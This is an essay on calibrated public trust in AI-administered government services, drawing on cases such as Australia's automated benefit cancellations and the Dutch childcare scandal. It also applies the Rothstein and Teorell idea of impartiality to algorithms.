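# When public trust in AI-administered public services is warranted

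## How public services use AI, and whom the citizen is asked to trust

Public trust in AI-administered public services is people's readiness to rely on government decisions that a computer system makes or shapes. Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer questions about benefits, estimate how hard it will be for a jobseeker to find work, search for fraud and, in at least one country, issue official records on request. An *AI administrator* is such a system together with the agency that runs it. Its *trustworthiness* is how competently, honestly and fairly it actually does what citizens rely on it to do. People who trust a service more than it deserves may accept a wrong refusal, while those who trust it too little may never claim money they are legally owed.

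Political scientists who study the quality of government ask which kinds of administration people come to trust, and psychologists who study automation ask when people defer to machines. Both need to know roughly what the machines do.

### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind of system applies fixed rules that programmers have written into software, so the same facts always produce the same result. Such a system does not learn, and many people would not call it AI, but a person whose payment stops has much the same problem however the software is designed.

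Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a large example. Unemployed people who receive income support must complete set tasks, such as attending appointments and applying for a minimum number of jobs, and can receive a demerit point if they miss one without a valid reason. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a person enters a penalty zone after five demerits and two checks on whether she is capable of the tasks. In that zone, she loses one week's payment for the first further failure and two weeks' for the second. After the third, her payment is cancelled, and she must wait four weeks and apply again.

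A review for the government found Australia's compliance system almost entirely automated, while New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden use automation in this field mostly for analysis and seldom for enforcement, according to InnovationAus' *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*. The Australian department paused parts of the system from 2024 because it had applied the law wrongly. The Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group that opposes the penalties, reported in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) that some of the paused cancellations resumed on 26 October 2026.

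To produce a statistical risk score, analysts fit a model to records of past cases with known outcomes, rather than writing the rule by hand. The model then estimates a probability for each new person. Sweden's Public Employment Service uses a tool called BÄR to predict a jobseeker's chance of finding work and to guide decisions about the support she gets. Because the score describes people with records like hers, it can be accurate for that group on average and still be wrong about her.

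Chatbots and assistants run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to reply to whatever a user types. The United States government launched one for the public, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (The News International, 2026) describes a site that draws on more than 29,000 official sources, answers questions about eligibility, forms and deadlines, and cites its sources for each answer. It cannot yet file an application, but *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that forms, applications and renewals are to follow from 2027. Other assistants are for government staff. France developed one called Albert to help civil servants search regulations and draft replies to citizens, with an official checking the final text.

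Unlike a chatbot, an agent carries out the steps of a task itself. Ukraine added one to Diia, its mobile app for public services, on 14 May 2026. At launch it could produce residence records for adults and children and take payment of traffic fines, and the ministry counted 3 million users in the first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*. These are easy cases because producing a residence record means looking something up, and nobody has to weigh an excuse or a medical history. The ministry also plans for the app to read what state registers hold about a person and offer them the benefits they qualify for, with the first such service due by the end of 2026, according to the Ukrainian-language report InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026).

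### Advising and deciding

Most of these techniques can be used either to advise an official, who then makes the decision, or to decide alone, with the output taking effect without anyone in between. BÄR advises, based on the description above, while the Ukrainian agent produces the record itself.

Formal rules do not always show whether a computer is assisting an official or making the decision itself. In Australia, the law gives officials the power to cancel a payment, and since 2022 it has required them to consider the person's circumstances first. Yet the magazine Information Age reported from the Ombudsman's findings that payments stopped as soon as officers recorded a failure in the system. The officers never began the decision that the law had left to them, so in practice the computer made it.

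How a government defines consequential AI also affects which systems get scrutiny. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Brookings think tank, describes a change in the American rule. In 2024 agencies had to report extra detail on AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes bearing on people's rights or safety. In 2025 the test became whether the AI was "the principal basis" for an outcome. Among the systems that Brookings could match across the two years, 32 lost their special designation, including nine law-enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency's stated reason was that the system was not the principal basis of a decision. A score that an official reads before every decision could significantly influence outcomes without being their principal basis, and so fall under the 2024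 rule but not the 2025 one.

A public chatbot fits neither description well, because it advises the citizen directly. If it wrongly tells someone that she is too young for a pension and she therefore never applies, no official has refused her anything and she has no decision to appeal.

### Where governments have put it

*Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, a review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, examines 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government, from tax administration to policing. Many are still pilots. The uses are concentrated in public services, civic participation and justice, with 45 in public service design and delivery. Dealing with the public is the most common activity, slightly ahead of internal operations. The summary in the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* sorts the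 uses by purpose, counting some more than once. It reports that 57% automate, streamline or tailor services, 45% support decisions or forecasts, and 30% aim to improve accountability or spot anomalies such as improper payments.

The 200 cases are not a random sample, and the OECD warns against generalising from them. Its staff collected them through desk research and from officials, so the cases lean towards projects that governments talk about. Officials also told the OECD that older and narrower systems may have become so ordinary that nobody reports them as AI any more, with tax administration a likely example. So the review may well undercount fixed rules and long-established scores, the systems that have affected people's money the longest. Larger databases, with nearly 1,500 uses in the European Union and about 700 in Latin America and the Caribbean as of March 2025, show a broadly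 similar spread across functions, although enforcement is the biggest category in the Latin American data.

The fullest count for 2026 comes from the United States. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives official totals of 1,757 uses in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial. Brookings reports nearly the same figure for 2025 but puts the growth at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of around 2,100. The 2025 total is therefore more certain than the growth rate, and Brookings adds that clearer reporting instructions probably produced some of the rise. Agencies marked 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact. They left out some of the required information on risk management for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation.

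### The parties behind one decision

Suppose a woman in Australia loses her job and applies for income support. She will deal with a website, a caseworker and perhaps a call centre. The initial and ongoing decisions about her payment depend on at least six parties, most of whom she will never meet.

The legislature, which wrote the rule, can write a bad one, and even the best software will then apply it to everybody. It can also change a rule while the software keeps applying the old version, as happened here. Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payments of anyone who had persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. An amendment that month let officials decide whether to do so. The Ombudsman found that the department developing the bill had consulted too little, both among its own teams and with the agency responsible for carrying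 out the change. The software kept cancelling payments automatically, and 964 people lost their income support before the department's secretary ordered a pause in July 2024. Another 45 lost theirs after the order.

In this case, several bodies share the agency's role. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia pays or cancels the benefit. Private employment firms under contract set tasks for most claimants and, at some stages, also judge their excuses for missing them. When responsibility is spread this widely, it is easy to lose track of who is responsible. Quality checks at both public bodies missed the unlawful cancellations, and officials were slow to stop the error once they had found it. In August 2026 DEWR was still working out whom it might owe compensation, and it had not published even a draft of the digital safeguards that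 the 2022 law required.

Citizens are also asked to trust the supplier. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully operational American systems for which agencies disclosed the origin. America.gov uses Google's language model, Gemini, according to the company's announcement, *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov* (Kelly, 2026). An agency that buys a system may lack the staff to examine it, and may keep defending its output long after it should have doubted it. British prosecutors wrongly pursued hundreds of people who ran local post offices because a faulty accounting system, which was not AI, showed money missing from their branches. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) cites the case to show the harm that unchecked software output can cause.

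The model, or the coded rule in a simpler system, turns the claimant's data into a result. It can be wrong at random or wrong about a particular group. In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, described in the same OECD chapter, the authorities wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud after an algorithm disproportionately singled out those with dual nationality or a migrant background. Language models can also give fluent but false answers. An agency cannot always reconstruct why a learned model produced a result, so the claimant may get no reason to contest.

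An official may be assigned to review the system's output before it reaches the claimant, but this does not ensure that the official really examines the case, and the Australian officers did not.

The appeal body comes last. It might be a tribunal, a court or an ombudsman, and it can be too slow, too expensive or overloaded. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases of AI tools increasing the number of submissions to governments. Some German social courts attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims. The same tools also help people who could not have drafted an appeal on their own. An overloaded office can protect itself most quickly by charging a fee or adding some other hurdle, but Schmitz and colleagues point out that this often makes access less equal.

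The first four of these six parties can introduce errors into her case, and the official and the appeal body are there to correct them. A claimant who can reach a good appeal body can tolerate some doubt about the software. But she still has to notice that something is wrong, and a person who had never heard of the 2022 amendment had no reason to suspect that her cancellation was unlawful.

### Trust, satisfaction and use

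*Institutional trust* is trust in public bodies such as the civil service, the courts or the national government. *Social trust* is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Governments often report how many people use a digital service and how satisfied they are with it, but these figures do not measure either kind of trust. Use is only behaviour, and satisfaction is a judgement of a service already received. A claimant may be satisfied with a quick and courteous service that has underpaid her if she does not know the right amount.

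The OECD's 2025 trust survey, reported in 2026, measured trust in the civil service separately from confidence in government use of AI. People satisfied with administrative services were 5.4 percentage points more likely to trust the civil service. When asked about six expectations of government agencies using AI, 35% of people were not confident that any would be met. More people expected better-tailored services (43%) than fair treatment (35%). People who trusted their government tended to be more hopeful about its AI, but people in high-trust countries were not reliably more hopeful than those in low-trust ones. The AI questions concerned future use, and up to a quarter of people were neutral or did not know on each, so the answers are closer to guesses than to judgements of any actual service.

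*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found researchers also using trust, attitude and acceptance interchangeably, although acceptance means a willingness to use something. The review notes that trust in an institution can stand in for confidence in its AI. A survey of opinion about an algorithm may therefore be measuring the reputation of the agency that uses it.

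In public services, use is the weakest evidence of trust. A claimant who distrusts the state's software can't go elsewhere, as a shopper could, so she has to put up with it or go without the money. The 3 million users of Ukraine's agent show that people wanted residence records and an easy way to pay fines, but not whether they trusted the agent. The pressure to use such services may also grow. *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that when America.gov opened, the president signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with it. Participants in workshops for the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *How might artificial intelligence affect the trustworthiness of public service delivery?* worried that making access depend on accepting a technology would be coercive. Avoidance is just as hard to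 interpret, since a person may avoid a service she would trust because she has no smartphone.

So a government could have millions of users and good satisfaction scores for a system that treats some of them unlawfully. A claimant would benefit from trusting the service only as much as it deserves, but she has to judge that while seeing very little of the chain behind the decision on her claim. When is trust in an AI administrator warranted, and how could a citizen tell?

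## Calibrated trust, and how it differs from high trust

Calibrated trust responds to evidence of trustworthiness, so it rises and falls with how trustworthy a service is. High trust is easier to measure and, for a government, more convenient. Smith, Gillespie and colleagues point out in *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (2026) that people who trust public authorities comply with them more readily and are more willing to accept new AI systems. The OECD saw public resistance as a possible obstacle in almost half of the government uses of AI that it reviewed. But an agency can benefit from high trust even while its service treats people badly, at least until they find out.

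The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that people should trust those who are trustworthy and refuse to trust those who are not, so more trust is the wrong aim. Smith and colleagues draw on her work to argue that an agency can make its service trustworthy and show that it has done so, but each person decides whether to trust it.

Busuioc and Maggetti make a similar case about AI in government in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*. They write that much research on citizens' attitudes offers ways to raise trust but doesn't assess whether the systems deserve it. An agency that used these methods could end up with "manufactured trust", which people would hold however well or badly the system performed. According to Flanders and Nungsari (2026) in *Conditional Values*, Busuioc and Maggetti's 2026 article *Worthy of Trust?* argues for calibrating trust rather than simply maximising it.

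Gulati argues in *Earned, Not Manufactured* (2026) that people often trust chatbots because of human-like cues and other design choices, which work whether or not the system meets any standard. A department could probably raise trust in its benefits assistant by making the replies friendlier, without correcting any wrong answers.

### Matching trust to the service

Engineers developed the idea of calibration for pilots, plant operators and other people who supervise machines. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish three ways trust can fit a machine well or badly. *Calibration*, in their narrow sense, is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. *Resolution* is how finely that trust varies with capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to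 one function of the machine, or to its condition at a particular time.

A tax assistant might be reliable on filing deadlines but unreliable on foreign pensions. Someone whose trust is specific accepts its answers about deadlines, checks its answers about pensions elsewhere, and reconsiders how much to trust it after a major software update.

Lee and See use *misuse* for relying on automation inappropriately and *disuse* for rejecting its capabilities. Both terms suit a pilot, who can switch the autopilot off, but a claimant usually can't switch off the automation. Her mistakes therefore take other forms, such as failing to appeal or never applying.

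Whether a service deserves trust also depends on who needs it and for what. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, call a system trustworthy in a situation if it meets the user's requirements there. The same assistant could therefore be trustworthy for a student with one part-time job but not for a self-employed carer with income from two countries. They count trust in a system as fully calibrated only when it is calibrated for every user in every situation. No public will meet that standard, so it makes sense to treat calibration as a matter of degree.

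Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, sets out the four combinations of trust and trustworthiness. For a claimant they might look like this:

| | The service deserves trust | The service does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| **She trusts it** | Warranted trust: she accepts a correct refusal and avoids a pointless appeal | Unwarranted trust: she accepts a wrong refusal and loses the money |
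| **She distrusts it** | Unwarranted distrust: she never claims a benefit that it would have paid correctly | Warranted distrust: she asks for the reasons, finds the error and appeals |

The political scientist Pippa Norris calls the two mismatches credulous trust and cynical mistrust in her 2022 book *In Praise of Skepticism*. The scepticism she recommends can end in trust. A sceptic uses an institution's past performance and the safeguards against dishonesty to predict what it will do.

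Maggetti regards trust in a bad system as the dangerous mismatch, because errors go unchecked, while distrust of a good system is cautious but has drawbacks. For benefits, the difference in harm is smaller than this suggests, because a family that never applies out of distrust loses as much money as one that a faulty system refuses. But unwarranted trust also harms other people, since an error that nobody questions will probably affect the next claimant too.

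### Trust that is right by luck

If a man who trusts every public agency happens to live in a country whose agencies are honest and competent, his trust matches what they deserve. He belongs in the top left cell of the table, and his trust is calibrated under the definition that Liebherr and colleagues use. But he would trust agencies just as much in a country where they were careless and dishonest. His trust is right only by chance, like the reading of a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a room at 20 degrees.

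*Blind trust* is trust that would stay the same if the service became less trustworthy. Someone who trusts blindly is right only by luck when the service is good, and so is a cynic who distrusts every agency and happens to live under bad ones. To exclude both cases, a definition of calibrated trust has to require that a person's trust match the service's trustworthiness because of evidence about the service, and that it be liable to change if the evidence does.

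As long as a service does not change, someone who trusts it blindly does as well as someone who trusts it carefully, and spends less time on it. Blind trust can cause harm when the service changes. Australia's automatic benefit cancellations, for example, became unlawful in 2022 without looking any different to claimants. A careful claimant might also have missed the change at first, but would have revised their opinion when the Ombudsman published his findings, while a blindly trusting one would not. Agencies also have less reason to keep a service good if the public will trust it regardless.

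Hardly anyone has time to investigate a government computer system, but people can respond to evidence at second hand. If a woman who has never read an audit would change her mind on hearing that an ombudsman had found unlawful decisions, her trust depends on the facts through the ombudsman and the news. Years of decent treatment by the same agency are evidence too, though they may make her slow to notice a change. Maggetti contrasts blind trust with "watchful trust", which vigilant oversight keeps in check, and notes that some scholars want "institutionalized distrust", meaning rules that build scepticism and verification into the oversight of AI. If that works, citizens can leave most of the watching to people whose job it is, but how well calibrated their trust is will then depend on how diligent and free to speak those people are.

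### Putting a number on it

Suppose four services decide 99%, 95%, 85% and 70% of cases correctly, and two groups of people estimate how accurate each service is.

| Service | Correct decisions | Public A expects | Public B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 99% | 87% | 95% |
| Tax | 95% | 87% | 90% |
| Permits | 85% | 87% | 80% |
| Benefits | 70% | 87% | 65% |

The mean squared error measures how badly a public's expectations fit the services. It is the average, across the four services, of the squared difference between the expected and actual figures. Public A's errors (expected minus actual) are −12, −8, +2 and +17 points. Their squares are 144, 64, 4 and 289, which average about 125. Public B's errors are −4, −5, −5 and −5, and their squares average about 23.

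B's expectations are more accurate than A's, although A looks better by the usual measures of trust. A trusts more on average, and its average is almost exactly the four services' true mean of 87.25%, while B's average of 82.5% is nearly 5 points too low. But the mean squared error is the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps around that average. For A the first part is less than 0.1 and the second is about 125, so practically all of A's error comes from being unable to tell the services apart. For B the first part is about 22.6 and the second about 0.2, because B is a little too pessimistic about every service by nearly the same amount. In Lee and See's terms, B has excellent resolution and A has none.

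This affects what people do. Suppose people ask an adviser to check a decision whenever they expect the service to be right less than 85% of the time. The members of A never ask, although the benefits office is right only 70% of the time. The members of B have their benefits decisions checked. They also have their permit decisions checked, which is unnecessary by a small margin.

If a government publicity campaign raises trust in every service by 5 points, B becomes almost perfectly calibrated, with an error of 0.25. The same campaign misleads A, whose error rises to about 148, mainly because its members now expect 92% from the benefits office. If the government could persuade everyone to expect 100% from all four services, trust would be as high as possible, but the error would be about 288, the worst score in the example.

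The score counts every service equally, although a wrong answer about a residence record is usually less serious than a cancelled payment. If the benefits office counted for ten times as much as each of the others, A's error would rise to about 239, while B's would still be only about 24. The score also ignores who suffers the errors. The tax service could be right 95% of the time overall but make all of its mistakes about a minority of one person in ten, who would then get a correct decision only half the time. A member of that minority who expects 50% would be right, even though she would look cynical compared with the 95% average.

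Trustworthiness requires more than correct decisions. Researchers commonly divide it into ability, benevolence and integrity. For a government, Smith and colleagues define these as competence, concern for citizens' interests, and honest and accountable conduct. A service could decide 95% of cases correctly and still mislead people about what it does with their data. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025), Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues argue that good design alone should not convince a person to trust an AI system if the social context gives her good reason to believe that someone is using it in tension with her interests. Her distrust may be justified even if the software performs well.

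To measure how well calibrated a real public's trust is, a researcher would need to know both what people expect and how the services perform. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) distinguishes a system's perceived trustworthiness from its actual trustworthiness, and a questionnaire can record only the first. Measuring the second requires carefully reviewing a sample of cases and counting the mistakes.

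### What people's trust follows today

The OECD's trust survey covers only people's expectations. Respondents rated their confidence in each of six possible outcomes of government AI from 0 to 10. The share who answered 6 or more was highest for better-tailored services (43%) and lower costs (42%). It was lower for humans keeping oversight and the final say in critical areas (37%), fair treatment (35%), openness about where and how agencies use AI (34%) and the protection of personal information (32%).

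Thirty-five percent of people were confident in none of the six, 25% in one or two, 19% in three or four, and 22% in five or six.

People who trust their government tend to be more hopeful about its use of AI, but countries with higher trust are not reliably more hopeful. In Norway and Iceland, as in Latvia and the Slovak Republic, more than 40% of people expressed low confidence in government use of AI. People in Korea and Switzerland were notably more positive.

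Comparing countries is a better test of calibration than comparing individuals. Two people in Norway have the same government, so if one trusts it and its AI while the other trusts neither, the quality of that government can't explain the difference unless it treats them differently. Governments sometimes do. Among people who felt they might face discrimination, 40% had no confidence in any of the six outcomes, and after the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal such fears are hard to call irrational. Still, much of the link between individuals probably reflects how trusting a person is in general. If expectations followed the quality of governments, they would tend to be higher in countries with more trust, but the OECD found no dependable link between the two across countries. This evidence is indirect, because a country's level of trust is an imperfect guide to how good its administration is,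 and many respondents knew little about what their government does with AI.

The OECD also estimated which opinions went with higher expectations, after adjusting for age, education, country, knowledge of AI and other views of government. People who thought their government would regulate new technologies appropriately were confident in 0.75 more of the six outcomes, on average. Those who expected their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions were confident in 0.39 more. Those who believed that public bodies use personal data only for legitimate purposes were confident in only 0.25 more, although data handling has far more to do with whether an AI service is safe to rely on. The OECD suggests that people may be judging whether their government can manage difficult problems in general. That is a reasonable thing to judge, but it doesn't help people tell a good chatbot from a bad risk score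 run by the same government.

Attitudes to the technology itself also matter. The share of people who lack confidence in all six outcomes rises from 24% among those under 30 to 41% among those aged 50 or over, even though older people trust their national government slightly more. Flanders and Nungsari studied the broader question of what predicts whether people think AI is good or bad for humanity, using provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 countries. The strongest predictor was optimism about science and technology in general.

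None of this shows how people would react if they knew how well a system worked. Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters*, tested this with 2,661 members of a German online panel. Half read about an algorithm that predicts burglaries so that police can watch high-risk areas more closely, and the others read about one that predicts skin cancer so that high-risk patients get extra screening. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to see examples that correctly predicted either 5, 10 or 15% of the burglaries or cancers that occurred, or 85, 90 or 95%. Everyone answered four questions about whether to adopt such algorithms, which the researchers combined into a score for support from 0 to 1.

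The large difference in performance hardly affected support. In policing, average support was 0.60 among people who saw the poor algorithms and 0.63 among those who saw the good ones. For skin cancer, the figures were 0.64 and 0.66. After adjusting for other characteristics, good performance raised support by 0.02 to 0.03. People with the highest trust in the institutions concerned were more supportive than those with the lowest, by 0.11 to 0.12 in policing and 0.15 to 0.17 in health care. Fear of technology had the strongest association with support, which was about 0.6 lower in policing and 0.4 to 0.45 lower in health care among the most fearful people than among the least fearful.

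These figures need care because few people are at either extreme of institutional trust. A more typical difference in trust, of one standard deviation, corresponds to about 0.03 more support. Replacing an algorithm that misses nine burglaries in ten with one that catches nine in ten had roughly the same effect, which is remarkably small for such a large improvement.

Respondents also had some reason to pay little attention to performance. The percentages covered only the burglaries or cancers that an algorithm caught and left out its false alarms, so a system that flagged every street in Germany would score 100% on burglaries. The questions were about adopting such algorithms in general, so respondents could reasonably give limited weight to a few examples. Wenzelburger and colleagues add that people probably had no idea what counts as good performance and that many of them rushed through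 the introduction. Because the researchers randomised only performance, they also cannot show that trust in institutions caused the greater support. Even so, the results look like a clear case of poor resolution. The researchers conclude that citizens may accept a bad algorithm, or reject a good one, for reasons unrelated to how it works.

### When trust in the agency should carry over

*Trust transfer* occurs when people extend their trust or distrust in an agency to the AI it uses. It would explain the German association between institutional trust and support, and part of the OECD's results. Flanders and Nungsari call this stewardship and contrast it with substitution, in which people favour AI because they distrust the humans it might replace, whom they may see as corrupt.

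People's trust in an agency often extends only partly to its AI. In the OECD survey, 52% thought a public agency would use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, but only 32% were confident that agencies would protect personal information when using AI. The two questions differ somewhat, since an honest agency can still suffer a data breach, but the gap suggests that many people who trust an agency trust its AI less.

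Withholding some trust may be right. A citizen who has dealt with a tax office for years but knows nothing about its risk score has to judge the score from her experience with the office. That is sensible to the extent that an agency's general quality predicts the quality of its AI.

How much trust should carry over from an agency to its AI depends on how well the agency's quality predicts the AI's. Suppose somebody rated many agencies and their AI systems, measuring each rating in standard deviations from the average. If the correlation between the two ratings is *r*, the best linear guess about an AI system is *r* times its agency's rating. With an *r* of 0.5, an agency 2 standard deviations above average would probably have AI about 1 standard deviation above average. Trust should carry over fully only if *r* is 1, and not at all if *r* is 0. Citizens also have to judge an agency by its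 reputation, which is a weaker predictor. If reputation has a correlation of 0.7 with the agency's general quality, and is related to the AI only through that quality, its correlation with the AI's quality is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35.

These numbers are only illustrations, and the real correlation probably varies with the kind of system. It should be fairly high for software that an agency writes, tests and corrects itself. An office that keeps careless records will train its model on them, and one that ignores complaints about its clerks will probably ignore complaints about its software too. The correlation should be lower for products from an outside supplier, because good and bad agencies can buy the same one. A good agency may choose better and test more thoroughly, but its reputation may come from decades of work that its staff understood well, which is weak evidence that they can examine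 a language model.

Distrust of one public service can carry over to another and mislead people about it, as happened in Australia. In 2018, Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines for the state of New South Wales, introduced an AI system. According to Smith and colleagues, public trust in government technology had been damaged by the failure of Robodebt, a federal system that sent out debt notices automatically. Because a different government had run Robodebt, its failure was only weak evidence about Revenue NSW.

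But Revenue NSW had a poor record of its own. It had automated the orders it uses to take unpaid debts from people's bank accounts, and the number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. The process did not consider whether a debtor was vulnerable. The state's Ombudsman found that fully automating the process, with no human judgement, was unlawful. A debtor who knew this history would have had good reason to be wary of the agency's next system.

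The new system was much better. The agency designed it to identify people who were likely to be vulnerable and stop the automatic orders against them. A caseworker then contacted each person it flagged and could offer alternatives to payment, such as an education or drug rehabilitation programme. A later peer review and the state's AI review committee found the system consistent with the government's ethics policy.

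A debtor who judged by the agency alone would have trusted both systems equally, although one had acted unlawfully and the other was there to protect her. She might also have been slow to change her mind. In some of the automation studies that Liebherr and colleagues discuss, users lost more trust when a system became less reliable than they gained when it improved by a comparable amount. An agency that repairs a bad service may therefore face unwarranted distrust for some time, while one whose good service gets worse may keep its reputation until someone discovers the errors.

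## Impartiality as a standard for officials and for algorithms

Before people can sensibly extend their trust in an agency to its AI, they need some idea of what makes either one good. In *What Is Quality of Government?*, Rothstein and Teorell (2008) proposed a single standard for officials, impartiality, and used it to define the quality of government. They had human officials in mind, but their definition concerns what goes into a decision, so it can also apply to software.

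### Rothstein and Teorell's definition

An official is impartial if, when applying a law or policy, she considers only the facts about the person and the case that the law or policy specifies beforehand. She may still consider a shortage of time or money, because that is not a fact about the person. She also must not be a party to the case, directly or indirectly. Officials break this rule when they take bribes, and also when they favour relatives or discriminate against a minority, even if they gain no money from it.

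Rothstein and Teorell illustrate the problem with two run-down coffee sheds opposite an airport on the Caribbean island of St Lucia. The women who ran them had a beautiful spot by the beach and plenty of tourists waiting nearby, but had never bought proper tables and chairs. They did not own the land, so the authorities could evict them at any time. They also expected that if they opened a real restaurant, the health inspectors would demand more in bribes than they could pay.

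The definition covers only how officials use power. Political equality is the basic democratic principle on the *input side* of politics, where voters and parties decide what the laws will be. Rothstein and Teorell argue that impartiality should be the matching principle on the *output side*, where officials apply those laws to individuals.

Rothstein and Teorell deliberately leave the content of the laws open. A parliament may have good reasons to cut pensions and spend more on families with children, but there is no impartial way to choose between the two groups. Once it has chosen, an official who pays the family allowance is acting impartially, but would not be if they refused it to a family because of their ethnic background. Rothstein and Teorell also worry that if experts could define good government as good policy, voters would have little left to decide. The evidence also did not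 tie quality of government to small government, since the Nordic countries, which tax and spend heavily, ranked near the top of most lists.

They thought earlier definitions of good government were either too broad or circular. The World Bank's definition covered almost everything in politics. Some economists called a government good if it helped the economy grow, but researchers who define it that way can't then test whether good government causes growth.

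### How impartiality differs from nearby ideals

If a law pays a heating grant to every household with an income below €20,000, an impartial office considers only a household's income and whatever it needs to establish that income.

If one ethnic group is poorer than another, a larger share of its members will get a means-tested grant. Unequal outcomes therefore don't show that anyone was partial, but they are a reason to investigate, because a partial office would produce them too. Mistakes don't show partiality either. A clerk who misreads one payslip in ten, regardless of who sent it, is inaccurate but impartial. An official who refuses a man because of his accent is partial, even if the man's income later turns out to be over the limit.

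A decision process can be consistent without being impartial, though the two are easy to confuse, especially in software. A program that rejected everyone with a foreign surname would give the same answer every time, but it would be partial because surnames are not a legal criterion for the decision.

Efficiency can conflict with impartiality. An office might save money by dealing first with applications from well-educated neighbourhoods, because those applications contain fewer errors. Rothstein and Teorell put impartiality first in such conflicts because they think rights matter more than overall usefulness. But they expect impartiality and efficiency to go together often, since offices that hire on merit rather than connections tend to work better.

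The rule of law comes closest to impartiality. Without known rules that apply to everyone, impartial officials could not tell which cases are alike. But nurses, teachers and caseworkers make many decisions that no legal rule settles, and Rothstein and Teorell want those to be impartial too.

### Unjust laws and individual needs

Officials can apply a cruel law with perfect impartiality. Rothstein and Teorell accept that a state with apartheid-type laws has a low quality of government even if its civil servants are scrupulous, because such laws violate political equality on the input side. This reasoning works for laws that shut a group out of politics, but it is much weaker against a harsh law that a fairly elected parliament passes for everyone.

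Agnafors (2013), in *Quality of Government*, would include moral content in the definition of quality of government, along with efficiency, giving reasons for decisions, a principle of beneficence and other values. Rothstein (2013), in *The Three Worlds of Governance*, defends the narrow definition. He argues that nobody could measure such a complex standard, and that efficiency and prosperity are among the outcomes researchers hope quality of government will explain.

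*Quality of Government (QoG) as Impartiality* (Nistotskaya, 2020) reports another reply from defenders of the concept, which is that governments with discriminatory policies seldom apply them impartially, and that in most places the problem is biased application of sound policies. That may be true of human officials, but it is less reassuring about automation. Harsh rules have traditionally needed many clerks to carry them out, some of whom quietly made exceptions, whereas software makes only the exceptions that someone has programmed.

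The narrow definition is still more useful to a citizen deciding whom to trust, because it separates complaints about harsh laws, which require a better parliament, from complaints about officials who apply the law with bias, which require an appeal. But impartiality is only part of what makes a service trustworthy.

Feminist scholars have raised a different objection, that good care depends on attention to the particular person. A nurse who gave every patient the same amount of time would be a bad nurse. Rothstein and Teorell agree, but see no conflict with impartiality. A nurse who spends longer with sicker patients is serving the purpose of the policy. She would be partial if she spent longer with patients who had bribed her or shared her ethnic background.

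I think this reply succeeds, but it can make partiality hard for an outsider to prove. If a preschool's policy is simply to give each child the attention she needs, almost any fact about a child could be relevant to how much attention a teacher gives her.

Impartiality may also serve people unequally. Nistotskaya describes research by Suzuki and Demircioglu in which greater impartiality was associated with lower ratings of public schools and health care among people with less education and income. They recommend more flexible procedures for vulnerable citizens. These ratings measure perceptions, so they don't show that the services were worse.

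Other critics doubt that anyone can be impartial, because nobody can step outside their own background and commitments. Rothstein and Teorell ask only that officials know which considerations belong at work. In their example, a judge may read bedtime stories to his own children at home, even though not all children get them.

### When an algorithm is impartial

A fraud-risk score nearly always uses facts that the law on entitlement does not mention. The Dutch model for childcare benefits used the distance between a family's home and their childcare provider, though no law made families who lived farther away less entitled. If the definition of impartiality forbade using such facts, it would rule out almost every risk score, and it would also stop an experienced inspector from taking a second look at an odd claim.

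The best defence separates deciding who is entitled to a benefit from deciding whom to check. An agency could list in advance which facts may be used to select people for checks, and officials or software could then apply that policy impartially. Self-learning models fit such a policy poorly because each retraining can change which facts count and how much. The defence also fails if the agency stops a family's payments during the check, because it has then in effect used the score to make a decision about the benefit.

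Removing a forbidden fact from the data may not be enough to make a model impartial, because a permitted fact can stand in for it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants were born abroad, and that 140 of those 200 live in one district, along with 80 of the other 800. A model without any data on birthplace that flags everyone in the district would flag 70% of the foreign-born applicants and 10% of the rest.

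An analyst can test whether the district is only a proxy for birthplace by comparing people with the same birthplace inside and outside it. If those inside make no more mistakes, the district helped the model only by indicating where people were born. If they do make more, perhaps because a local nursery issues faulty invoices, the district helps predict mistakes independently of birthplace, though foreign-born people still face most of the checks. The agency needs birthplace data for this comparison, which privacy law may restrict.

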